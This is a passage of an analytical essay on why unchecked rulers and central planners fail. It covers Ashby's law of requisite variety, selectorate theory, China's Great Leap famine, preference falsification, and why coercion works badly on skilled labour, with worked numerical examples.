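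Shalizi's other objections would hold however powerful the computer. The program needs accurate data on what each factory can do, and people lie to planners. (*Optimizing things in the USSR* mentions a researcher who complained that 90 percent of his time went on cleaning data.) Large fixed costs, such as those of an airline route or a steel mill, make the problem far harder than linear programming. Somebody also has to choose what the program should maximise, which means deciding how many towels are worth one nappy and making similar judgements about millions of goods. Kantorovich avoided this by assuming that planners had already fixed the proportions. Even a dictator, whose preferences would be the only ones that counted, could not make all these judgements himself, because no human being has preferences about 12 million products. He would have to leave nearly all of them to officials,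 who would have to guess.

### Large firms

One reply to this argument is that if a company with hundreds of thousands of employees can plan, perhaps a country can too. Big companies plan internally, with no market between one department and the next. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor would see mostly green, in America as much as in the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations.

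Mises had answered a version of this in 1920. A firm's departments can keep meaningful accounts because the prices of their materials and labour come from markets outside the firm. Shalizi adds that a firm has a simple goal, to make money, and may ignore everything else. A ruler who runs a country like a company has no such goal, since it makes no sense for a whole economy to maximise its profits from itself. Firms also go bankrupt when they plan badly, and the rest of the economy carries on. Still, the example shows that central direction can work on a very large scale when there are outside prices to plan with, although Hayek's admirers sometimes write as if it could not.

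### Requisite variety

A more general argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated control as a game in which the world makes a move, called a disturbance, and the controller answers with a response. The two together produce an outcome. Here is a small example, with the outcomes as letters:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
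| Disturbance 1 | a | b |
| Disturbance 2 | b | a |
| Disturbance 3 | c | d |
| Disturbance 4 | d | c |

A controller who wants outcome a every time can get it against the first two disturbances but not the others. At best, he can limit the outcomes to two, such as a and c. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) proved the general rule that if no single response gives two disturbances the same outcome, the number of different outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

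Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely disturbances and 10 responses. Each response produces a given outcome, such as a normal harvest, for at most one disturbance, so the ten responses together can produce it for at most ten. However clever the controller is, the 1,000 disturbances will therefore lead to at least 1,000/10 = 100 different outcomes. Keeping the outcome the same for every disturbance would take 1,000 responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, and he also stated it in logarithms. The uncertainty about the disturbance is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. The responses can remove at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, which leaves about 6.64 bits, the logarithm of 100.

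The result is pure arithmetic, so the only thing to dispute is whether its condition holds, and often it does not. A full granary, for example, protects a city against drought, locusts and blight. If each response could give up to 20 disturbances the same outcome, the minimum would fall from 100 outcomes to 5, and at 100 disturbances per response the law would no longer rule out perfect control. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, moving more randomly or less randomly. A critic who cites Ashby against a ruler therefore has to show that the country's problems need different treatment. That is plausible for the troubles of 50,000 factories, but much less so for an epidemic, where nearly everyone needs the same vaccine.

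The ruler can also hire people. A thousand officials with ten responses each have far more variety than he has alone. But Ashby also showed that a regulator's control is limited by how much information it can take in and pass on. A ruler who makes one decision a minute for twelve hours a day makes 720 decisions a day, and would need more than two months to make a single decision about each Soviet factory. If officials decide instead, the factories may do well, but the officials supply the necessary variety and the ruler no longer controls the details.

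### Complexity at different scales

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, extend Ashby's idea by asking how many people or parts have to act together. They define a system's complexity as the length of the description needed to specify its behaviour, which is at most log₂ N bits for a system with N possible behaviours. They define the scale of a behaviour as the number of parts it coordinates. A complexity profile graphs a system's complexity at each scale.

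If all the workers in a factory join one assembly line, they can make huge numbers of one car, which is low complexity at a large scale. If they all work separately, they can make many different things but only a few of each. For a fixed set of workers with fixed abilities, the area under the complexity profile stays constant, so coordinating them more reduces the variety of what they can make. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam think Soviet planners overlooked this. The planners saw competing firms as wasteful duplication, and by combining them they created an economy that could carry out large projects but adapted badly.

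When everyone in a hierarchy has to act together, the people at the top choose what everyone does, so the choice can be no more complex than the people at the top can manage. Matching actions to circumstances is also harder than it looks, because there are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten actions one-to-one with ten circumstances. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam conclude that a hierarchy must fail if its large-scale decisions are too complex for any individual or committee, and they give command economies as the clearest example.

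Put that way, the conclusion is close to true by definition. The theory offers little help in identifying which decisions are too complex, because nobody has measured the complexity of allocating steel or the capacity of a politburo. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam concede that they use rough proxies, but argue that these are enough where the mismatch between complexity and capacity is large. They also don't think that decentralised systems are always better. A large top-down organisation is suited to making and delivering vaccines, but not to managing individual patients' care. A country can also escape the limit without abolishing its hierarchy. If the central government lets cities adopt different policies, and cities copy the ones that succeed elsewhere, they can arrive at better policies than anyone in the capital could have designed.

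### What the state simplifies

Rulers have long simplified complicated societies to govern them, which James Scott called legibility in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Officials need standard surnames, measures and land records to tax, conscript or plan for people, and they tend to change local practices that do not fit these standards.

Scott's opening case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted to know how much revenue a forest would yield, so they counted timber and firewood. Their tables left out the fodder, thatch, medicinal plants and game that peasants took from the same woods. Foresters then replanted the woods to match the tables, often with Norway spruce of a single age in straight rows. The first generation of trees did very well, partly because the old mixed forest had built up the soil. The damage took most of a century to show. Scott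 quotes a German forester who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

Scott's foresters were competent and honest. They left things out because nobody can manage a forest from an office without doing so, and they could not have known which omissions would prove important. A wise ruler would have the same problem. But simplification also makes public health, pensions and equal treatment possible, as Scott accepted. He also chose his cases because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often such schemes work. Private timber companies also plant monocultures, so the problem is not limited to governments.

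Scott argued that simplification tends to turn into disaster when officials have great confidence in their own scientific plans, the state is willing to use force to carry them out, and society is too weak to resist. The last two conditions come close to describing unchecked rule.

### Whether machine learning changes the debate

Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument, even if Hayek was right about his own time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this suggestion into a model with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain's head office and the managers of two of its cafés. All three can put effort into the business, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and how much they put in depends on who owns the assets.

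Central ownership helps when the cafés gain from joint direction. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value she could still obtain without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership is certainly better if

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value on her own, joint direction would have to raise the return on her effort by more than 60 percent. The result reverses when the managers have local knowledge that nobody can take from them. Headquarters can own the ovens, but they are useless to it without the manager who knows the customers. If she owns the ovens instead, she has more reason to learn, and headquarters' incentives don't change. This argument reaches Hayek's conclusion from incentives to acquire knowledge.

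In the model, AI makes local knowledge transferable. Software can learn an expert's techniques from recordings and transcripts, and a retailer's head office can use till data to know more about a shop's customers than the shopkeeper does. Once headquarters can own the knowledge too, the case for central ownership returns. AI also lets people at the centre process far more information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they consider the early evidence largely consistent with this.

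They are probably right that AI weakens Hayek's argument as he stated it in 1945. Much of the information he thought could never reach a central office now reaches it every night. But the till data record what people bought at market prices, often with a competitor nearby. A planner who abolished those markets would lose the source of the data. Like Mises's large firm, the firm in the model plans with prices that others have produced.

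Local people can use AI as well. If every firm has software that finds new suppliers and changes its products weekly, the economy a planner must track becomes more complicated even as his tools improve. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a different problem. In its model, people who work things out for themselves also add a little to what the community knows, and advice from AI agents can replace that effort. A central system might then run short of the knowledge it was built to collect.

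Tests of the question are still at an early stage. Fernández Salguero built a simulated economy with 150 sectors and compared a computational planner with two kinds of market. The planner did far better, with an average welfare loss of 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. But only the planner, not the firms, could use the table showing which goods are needed to make which others. In a typical run, about 41 percent of sectors also had no firms, so the market could not supply their products. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws and concludes that the simulation does not show planning to be superior. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations* (2026) restates Mises's problem in formal logic but expressly excludes an all-knowing planner, so it cannot settle how well a superhuman intelligence would plan.

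### Rulers who keep markets

The arguments about missing prices and the amount of computation a plan requires are objections only to central planning. They would apply equally to an elected parliament that nationalised everything, but not to a dictator who lets people trade. Lee Kuan Yew could have agreed with nearly everything Mises and Hayek wrote about prices, since Singapore under him had private firms and open trade. China's rapid growth also came after its leaders let markets back in.

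Such a ruler still has to make the decisions that markets do not make, about wars, prisons, schools and whose street gets attention first. Mises noted that no price captures the beauty of a waterfall that a new waterworks would spoil, and thought that people have to weigh such things directly. A ruler can weigh them for himself, but he can't do it for millions of people whose values differ from his. In 1980, when China was already freeing its farmers to sell in markets, its leaders adopted the one-child policy, relying partly on projections by a group under Song Jian, a missile scientist. The projections estimated the size of the population and included nothing about how much a family valued a second child.

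Elected governments have no prices for these things either, and they too make terrible mistakes. A ruler who wants to know what people think can run surveys, allow newspapers and let provinces try different policies. People may not tell him the truth, but if they do, a ruler who consults widely might know about as much as a parliament. The arguments from Ashby and from Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply to both, because they are about the limits on what any small group can control in detail, whether or not voters can dismiss it.

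The version of the argument that does count against every unchecked ruler concerns delegation. Hayek thought that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot". A sensible dictator can appoint such a person, but can also overrule him or take away what he has built. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager who doesn't own her ovens puts less effort into learning about her customers, because she has nothing to fall back on if headquarters turns against her. A provincial governor or factory owner under a dictator is in much the same position, so a ruler who cannot commit to respecting their decisions and property loses some of their knowledge as well as their investment.

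## The argument that rulers are misinformed, badly motivated and hard to replace

### Fear and false reports

A ruler who leaves prices to the market still has to know whether people are content, hungry or close to revolt, and much of what he hears comes from people who are afraid of him. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to condemn unrest in the city of Timișoara. Crowds had cheered him in the same square before, but this time people jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock. Within four days a firing squad had shot him and his wife.

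*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes Ceaușescu as a victim of what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they dare criticise him, and the less he can know who really supports him. Wintrobe concluded that a dictator has more reason to be afraid as his power grows. Gehlbach and colleagues accept that fear hides discontent but doubt this conclusion, because a police force that silences critics can also crush a revolt.

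In their model a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Crowds always cheer a popular ruler. They may also cheer an unpopular one, and repression makes this more likely. Suppose that a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular:

| Repression | Chance that crowds cheer an unpopular ruler | Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular |
|---|---|---|
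| Light | 0.1 | 0.87 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Severe | 0.9 | 0.43 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Under moderate repression, for example, it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57.

Suppose the opposition will rise unless it thinks the ruler is at least 80 percent likely to be popular. Under light repression, it believes the cheers and stays at home. Under moderate repression, it rises, and the ruler has to choose in advance whether to send out his troops, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or trust the cheers and lose power 43 percent of the time. Under severe repression, the highest level in the model, he can hardly believe the cheers, but he already pays his security forces, so he sends them out and survives.

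This result depends on the assumption that a ruler who mobilises his forces always wins. Ceaușescu's forces fired on protesters, but he fell when the army changed sides. A feared ruler may find his soldiers' loyalty as hard to judge as the public's. Even if he is safe, he has to govern a country he knows little about.

### Why stable regimes collapse

Fear also hides citizens' opinions from one another. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, studied preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political preference one does not hold privately. In his model, people choose a side by weighing the discomfort of lying against rewards and punishments that depend on how many others support each side. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. Each person therefore switches sides only when the opposition looks big enough.

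Suppose ten citizens dislike the government. One protests whatever happens. The second and third will each join once two others are protesting, the fourth needs three, the fifth needs four, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth never joins. At first only one person protests, and the government looks secure. Then the police beat the second citizen's brother, and she now needs only one companion. She joins, which brings in the third, who brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Nobody could have predicted this without knowing how many protesters each citizen was secretly waiting for.

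Iran is Kuran's best case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 his eventual successor, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately told associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Lenin also failed to foresee a revolution. In a talk in Switzerland early in 1917, he predicted that his generation would be dead before revolution came to Russia, but it began within weeks.

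Kuran chose these revolutions because they were surprises, so they can't show how often hidden discontent brings a government down. Plenty of unpopular regimes may last for decades because nothing triggers a revolt. But the theory gives a good reason not to treat public support for an autocrat as evidence that he rules well. Kuran also used it to explain why revolutionary governments soon start repressing people, including some who risked their lives for the revolution. He argued that their leaders remember how quickly the last government lost its support.

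### The Great Leap famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside, died in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961. In 1958 Mao Zedong had launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country quickly and finish collectivising its farms. Local officials competed to report record harvests. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of people who supposedly shared Peng's views. That autumn the state took a larger share of the grain than the year before, although the harvest had fallen.

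Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that rural China as a whole had enough food in 1959, even after the state had taken its share of the harvest. The countryside had about 2,329 calories per person per day, compared with an estimated 804 needed to prevent mass deaths and 1,871 needed for heavy labour and healthy children. Some places must therefore have had far less food than others, yet death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. The familiar account, in which frightened officials lied about the harvest and Beijing based its grain collection on their false figures, cannot fully explain the famine.

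Their explanation is that officials set each region's quota in advance, on the basis of past harvests, and could not easily change it. They also took a larger share from productive regions. Here is an example in kilograms of grain per person, with a plan to leave everybody 200:

| | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 250 |
| Quota | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest, 15 percent lower | 340 | 212.5 |
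| Left to eat | 140 | 162.5 |

People in the productive region end up hungrier. If officials had taken the planned shares (a half and a fifth) of the actual harvest, each region would have kept 170.

Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid quotas of this kind explain 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Because officials had faked so many figures, the researchers checked their results against harvests estimated from weather, land and population. They blame the rigidity on a weak state and political tensions, which made communication difficult. Even honest officials with poor communications could have made some of the same mistake. Meng and colleagues also cite research that attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to the radicalism of provincial politicians, who pushed quotas up. Fear and ambition therefore seem to account for less of the famine than is usually assumed, though nobody can cleanly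 separate their effects from those of the slow communication they helped to cause.

The delay that followed is harder to excuse. Death rates peaked in the spring of 1960, but the government did not begin a systematic response until that summer. It ended the famine only in 1961, by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside, which used up 30 million tons of reserves.

### Sen on famine and a free press

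The economist Amartya Sen thought democracy would have prevented the delay. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine. Newspapers and opposition parties tell the government that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to act. A government that tries can prevent a famine fairly easily by hiring the hungry for public works so that they can buy food. India's last famine before he wrote was in 1943, under British rule. China's economy was in many ways doing better than independent India's, but its leaders kept disastrous policies for three years, with no opposition party or free newspaper to criticize them.

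Critics have offered several counterexamples, including the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. In each case people starved under an elected government, and Niger's president publicly denied that there was a famine. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on how many deaths count as a famine and how free a country must be to count as a democracy. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Zimbabwe was a democracy under Sen's theory because its press would report a famine despite censorship and harassment, and because Robert Mugabe could not go on ruling if the people did not want him. Three years later Mugabe lost the first round of a presidential election and kept power through violence. If a famine had struck Zimbabwe in 2005, Sen's supporters could have said afterwards that the country had never been a democracy.

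Sen's rule is probably too absolute. But no estimate of the death toll in any of these elected governments' famines is close to China's, so the evidence still supports the weaker claim that a free press and elections make it very hard for a government to let millions starve.

### Who a ruler has to please

A ruler who knows about a famine still needs a reason to end it. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) developed selectorate theory to explain when leaders have such a reason. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition, of size W, is the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship, the coalition may be a few dozen generals and officials.

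Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100. He can split it among his W supporters, giving each 100/W, or spend it on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 1 to every citizen.

| Size of winning coalition (W) | Value to each supporter of a share of the money | Value to each supporter of the public good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1 |

The public good wins more support once W exceeds 100. In a country of a million people, clean water is worth a million in total, yet a ruler with 50 supporters does better by dividing the 100 among them. If he provides the water out of kindness, a rival can win over his supporters by promising them twice as much. Olson's stationary bandit could invest in his subjects because nobody threatened to replace him, but most rulers have to worry about the people around them.

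A ruler can also keep a small coalition cheaply. Suppose a rival will pay 50 supporters 2 each, but will choose them only after taking power. If the selectorate has 100 members, someone who helps the rival has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, so the rival's promise is worth 1. If it has 5,000 members, the chance is 1 percent and the promise is worth 0.02. The present ruler can therefore pay his supporters much less than 2 and keep the rest of the money. On this theory, a dictator benefits from letting millions of people hold party cards or cast votes, as long as he needs the support of only a few of them.

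Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, made the main empirical criticism. They re-examined a 2003 book in which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had tested the theory on data from many countries. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated (at about 0.8), so a test has to separate their effects. The book's regressions included only the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict. They therefore attributed any effect the two shared to coalition size, just as they would have without controlling for democracy. When Clarke and Stone included democracy itself, 33 of the 70 results either lost statistical significance or changed sign. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times the corrected figure.

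Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism of their technique but defended their conclusion with new tests. The selectorate and the coalition are also hard to measure. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* points out that many autocracies have no working rules for changing leaders, which makes it unclear who belongs to either group. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) replaced the old measure with one built from V-Dem's data and compared it with eight other indicators of regime type. The arithmetic applies to any ruler who depends on a few people he can pay, but it is still uncertain how much of the difference between real governments it explains.

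### Whether power corrupts

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders care most about staying in office. A supporter of the wise-ruler model could answer that a good person would rather lose power than buy off generals while people starve. That defence works only if good people seek power and stay good once they have it.

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had volunteers play a game for real money, in which a leader decided how much to pay himself and his followers. He could raise his own pay by choosing an option that left the group worse off overall. Leaders with more followers, or more freedom to choose, took such options more often. In a second experiment, people who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but power corrupted them too.

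Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. None of these volunteers had commanded an army or spent years surrounded by flatterers, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real ruler.

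Two experiments tested whether dishonest people are drawn to government work. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) asked students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. They could not identify individual lies, but some totals were much too high to be luck. Students with high totals were more likely to want a government job. Government nurses who reported high totals were also more likely to skip work fraudulently. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment in Denmark, where corruption is rare, and found that the more honest students preferred public service.

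So a job seems to attract dishonest people when it gives them something to steal. These studies cover ordinary government jobs, but an unchecked ruler can steal more than any clerk, so the position would probably attract dishonest people even more strongly. Plato apparently saw this danger, since his rulers own almost nothing and do not want to rule.

### Popper's question

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that philosophers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than "Who should rule?", the question they had asked since Plato. His test of a democracy was whether people could get rid of their government without bloodshed. He cared about error correction, a society's means of noticing and peacefully replacing bad policies as well as bad rulers.

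Popper's question still matters when people have chosen well, because rulers can get worse in office. Kleinfeld gives Kwame Nkrumah, Fidel Castro and Mugabe as examples of leaders who were very popular when they took power and later turned to corruption, personality cults and violence.

Voters can reduce the time a country spends under bad rulers by dismissing them early. Suppose half of all rulers turn out to be bad. If every ruler serves twenty years, the country spends half its time under bad ones. If voters dismiss bad rulers after four years and keep good ones for eight, that share falls to a third. A country that never dismissed anyone would have to choose well two times in three to match this.

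The reply to Popper is that somebody might find such a method. His argument also depends on voters recognising bad rulers. If they threw out good and bad alike after four years, the country would again spend half its time under bad rule, though no single bad ruler could last for twenty years. Shorter terms are an advantage when a ruler can do harm that grows with time or that nobody foresaw when he took office.

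### Succession

Even a ruler who stays good for life eventually dies, and the successor may be a bad ruler. The emperor Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic philosopher and probably the closest Rome came to Plato's ideal, left the empire to his son Commodus, who became one of its most notorious rulers. Choosing an heir outside the family is also risky, because a named successor gains power sooner if the ruler dies or is removed, which gives the ruler a reason to fear him. Mao's first designated heir, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody after Mao turned on him, and his second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country.

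Fear of the succession can also protect a bad ruler. According to Stanford GSB, the economist Gerard Padró i Miquel argued that President Daniel arap Moi's own ethnic group in Kenya got little from his corrupt government but had a reason to support him even if they disliked him. Ousting him would have meant a chaotic succession, and the next ruler might have been just as corrupt and favoured another group.

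Autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, according to an Independent Institute review of the 2003 book on selectorate theory. When they fall, the insiders who share their power are usually responsible. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. About two-thirds fell in coups and only about one in nine in popular uprisings. Insiders may want to remove an autocrat for reasons unrelated to how he governs.

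Autocratic regimes usually survive the death of a ruler. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine out of ten cases. This may reassure defenders of autocracy who fear chaos after a ruler's death, but it also suggests that a bad regime is likely to outlast its founder.

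### Collective leadership and term limits

Supporters of unelected government can answer many of these objections by proposing rule by a group. Its members can tell a leader that he is wrong, replace him when he fails and agree on an heir. Beatriz Magaloni (2008), in *Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule*, argued that autocracies run by a party last longer than those run by soldiers because a party makes a dictator's promises to share power more believable. But a group can also share the proceeds of bad government, so a party's long rule doesn't prove that it governs well.

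Mexico is the best example of term limits working without real electoral competition. From 1934 to 2000 every president came from the same ruling party, served one six-year term and left office, usually after choosing his successor. Other ambitious politicians had a reason to enforce the rule because each could hope for a turn. China limited its president to two terms in 1982, after its experience with Mao. In 2018 the legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay president beyond two terms.

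Term limits work only if someone is strong enough to enforce them against the ruler. In Mexico the party was strong enough, which meant that no president had fully unchecked power. A defender of the wise-ruler model who relies on term limits has accepted Popper's main point and is arguing only about who should be able to remove the ruler.

### Polls, managed elections and a half-free press

A ruler who doubts that public support is sincere can try to measure it, for example with a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing whether they support the ruler. Researchers show half the sample a list of three politicians and ask how many they support, but not which ones. The other half see the same list with the ruler added. If the first group supports 1.2 names on average and the second supports 2.0, the difference of 0.8 implies that about 80 percent support the ruler. Timothy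 Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in 2015 and estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 80 percent, roughly ten points below what people said when asked directly. Fear was apparently distorting the polls less than many outsiders assumed. But the method is better suited to measuring support for one man than to finding out which of a thousand local officials is lying about the harvest.

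Gehlbach and colleagues found that a partly rigged election can help the ruler too. In the example with moderate repression, he could hold an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins by fraud one time in three if he is not. After a victory, the opposition thinks he is 80 percent likely to be popular, which is just enough to deter it from challenging him. His chance of surviving without troops rises from 57 to 71 percent. But holding such an election can also lead him to choose a more repressive regime, because he has less to fear from hidden discontent. In the model, this happens when a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build. When it is easy, he may choose less repression.

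He can also let newspapers expose corrupt or incompetent local officials while forbidding them to criticise him. This gives him information his subordinates would rather hide, and China has at times allowed such reporting. The method fails when the mistake comes from the top, as the grain quotas did in 1959. It also requires reporters and doctors to guess correctly which bad news is welcome. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be Covid-19.

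### When democracies fail to correct mistakes

Democracies correct some mistakes much better than others. Sen himself, with Jean Drèze, pointed out in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's ordinary death rate was far higher than China's. They calculated that the difference accounted for as many extra deaths in India every eight years as China's famine had caused. China's unelected rulers had done more to provide basic health care. A child's death from diarrhoea in a poor village usually isn't news the way a famine is, and Indian voters rarely threw out a government over such deaths.

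Elections also give little protection to people who suffer from a policy but have no vote. Americans re-elected George W. Bush in November 2004, a month after his government's inspectors reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of the weapons he had invaded to remove. Most of the people who died in the war were Iraqis. Voters punished his party in 2006, when it lost both houses of Congress, but American troops did not leave until 2011.

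## The argument that coercion has become less effective

Even an autocrat needs other people to grow food, run power stations and guard prisons. Some critics of unchecked rule think threats are becoming a less effective way to get this help. They combine an old claim, that every ruler depends on other people's obedience, with a newer one, that modern work is hard to extract by force.

### Rule as resting on obedience

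In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has only the power they give him. His remedy was for people to stop obeying. But he also saw that a tyrant can manage without most people's support. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand more hold posts under the six hundred.

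Hume made a similar point nearly two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion, either that he had a right to rule or that they gained from his rule. Hume added that a tyrant's own bodily strength does not reach far, and that the rest of his power depends on what we think of him or on what we presume other people think. That last possibility weakens the argument, because people who all hate a ruler may all obey him if each expects the others to, as with Kuran's ten citizens.

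In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) turned the idea into a theory of how to bring governments down. He listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six require cooperation, including punishment, because people have to make the arrests. The more closely rulers want to control a society, the more help they need. Punishment also fails if people refuse to give in to it, as soldiers refuse to retreat under fire. Sharp thought that isolated individuals could rarely resist in this way, so he stressed the importance of independent bodies such as churches, unions and town councils.

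Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects leaves out much of what makes people obey. Workers could in principle walk out of a factory and set up their own elsewhere, but in practice the police would evict them from the new site and the old company would hire replacements. Workers also differ in pay, status, sex and ethnicity, and many of them benefit from the system that exploits them. Martin still thought activists would find Sharp's theory more useful than the structural theories he compared it with.

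If these writers are right, their premise was as true of Nero as it is of any ruler today, so it can't show that coercion has become less effective. A decline would require some change in the help that rulers need.

### Why threats work badly on skilled labour

People who argue that coercion has become less effective usually point to changes in the kind of work people do. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, tried to explain why slave owners relied on pain in some jobs and rewards in others. He distinguished work that mainly needs effort, such as hauling ore, from work that mainly needs care, such as tending vines. The threat of a whipping makes people work harder, but it also makes them anxious and therefore careless.

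In Fenoaltea's notes on mining, which draw partly on colonial Potosí in modern Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore while the skilled men at the seam were free. His figures for farming show how much damage a careless worker could do. In a Roman vineyard, one slave could tend about five iugera (a little over three acres), and planting and improving that much land cost roughly five times the slave's price. On a plantation in the American South, the buildings, animals, tools and other property that a slave could easily damage were worth only about a quarter of the average slave's price. American planters had less to lose from carelessness, and they relied heavily on gangs and whips. But Fenoaltea was explaining a pattern historians already knew, so these cases support his theory less than a successful prediction would.

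Dari-Mattiacci, in *Slavery and Freedom*, explains the same pattern by how much the master can see. A threat is cheap if the master can tell who is working, because he seldom has to carry it out, whereas he has to pay a promised reward every time. With complex work, he makes mistakes. Here is an invented example in which working hard costs a slave 10 units of discomfort:

| | Simple task | Complex task |
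|---|---|---|
| Chance that the master punishes a slave who shirks | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Chance that he punishes a slave who works hard | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Pain he must threaten to make hard work worthwhile | 10.2 | 25 |
| Average pain he inflicts on a slave who works hard | 0.1 | 7.5 |

Hard work on the complex task lowers the chance of punishment by only 0.4, so the punishment must be at least 10/0.4 = 25. The master then inflicts it on nearly a third of his good workers. If he paid a lot for them or trained them himself, he is damaging his own investment and may do better to offer rewards.

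Complex work gives a coercer a reason to add rewards to his threats, but it does not force him to give up the threats. Roman masters rewarded slaves who ran businesses or did other complex work, but kept them as slaves until they bought their freedom. Some did, and a few ended up richer than senators. Stalin's secret police also used rewards in their prison design bureaus, where engineers ate better than other prisoners and could hope for early release. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a successful bomber in one of these bureaus before he was freed in 1941.

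Dari-Mattiacci also points out that how well threats work depends on the technology for monitoring people. Much skilled work is now done on computers that can record every step. If an employer or a government could use those records to tell good work from bad, threats would become more effective again.

### A worked example

Suppose that a ruler can either force people to do a task or pay them for it. These figures are invented:

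| | Output if forced | Cost of guards | Ruler keeps | Output if paid | Wages | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual task | 80 | 20 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Skilled task | 90 | 60 | 30 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Force reduces output in both cases. The ruler still gains by using it on the manual task, because he saves more in wages than the combined cost of lost output and guards. On the skilled task he loses 70 by using force, because frightened people produce less than a third of what they could and he has to hire expensive experts to check their work.

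If the ruler had to treat everyone alike, he would switch to wages once more than about 22 percent of tasks were skilled. This is the strongest form of the argument, because skilled work has grown enormously since nearly everybody farmed. But he can pay the engineers and force the miners, which would earn him more than either method alone. The result also depends on how badly people work under threat. If better monitoring raised forced output on the skilled task from 90 to 170, the ruler would keep 110, and force would earn him more than wages there too.

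### Long chains of work, and the chance to leave

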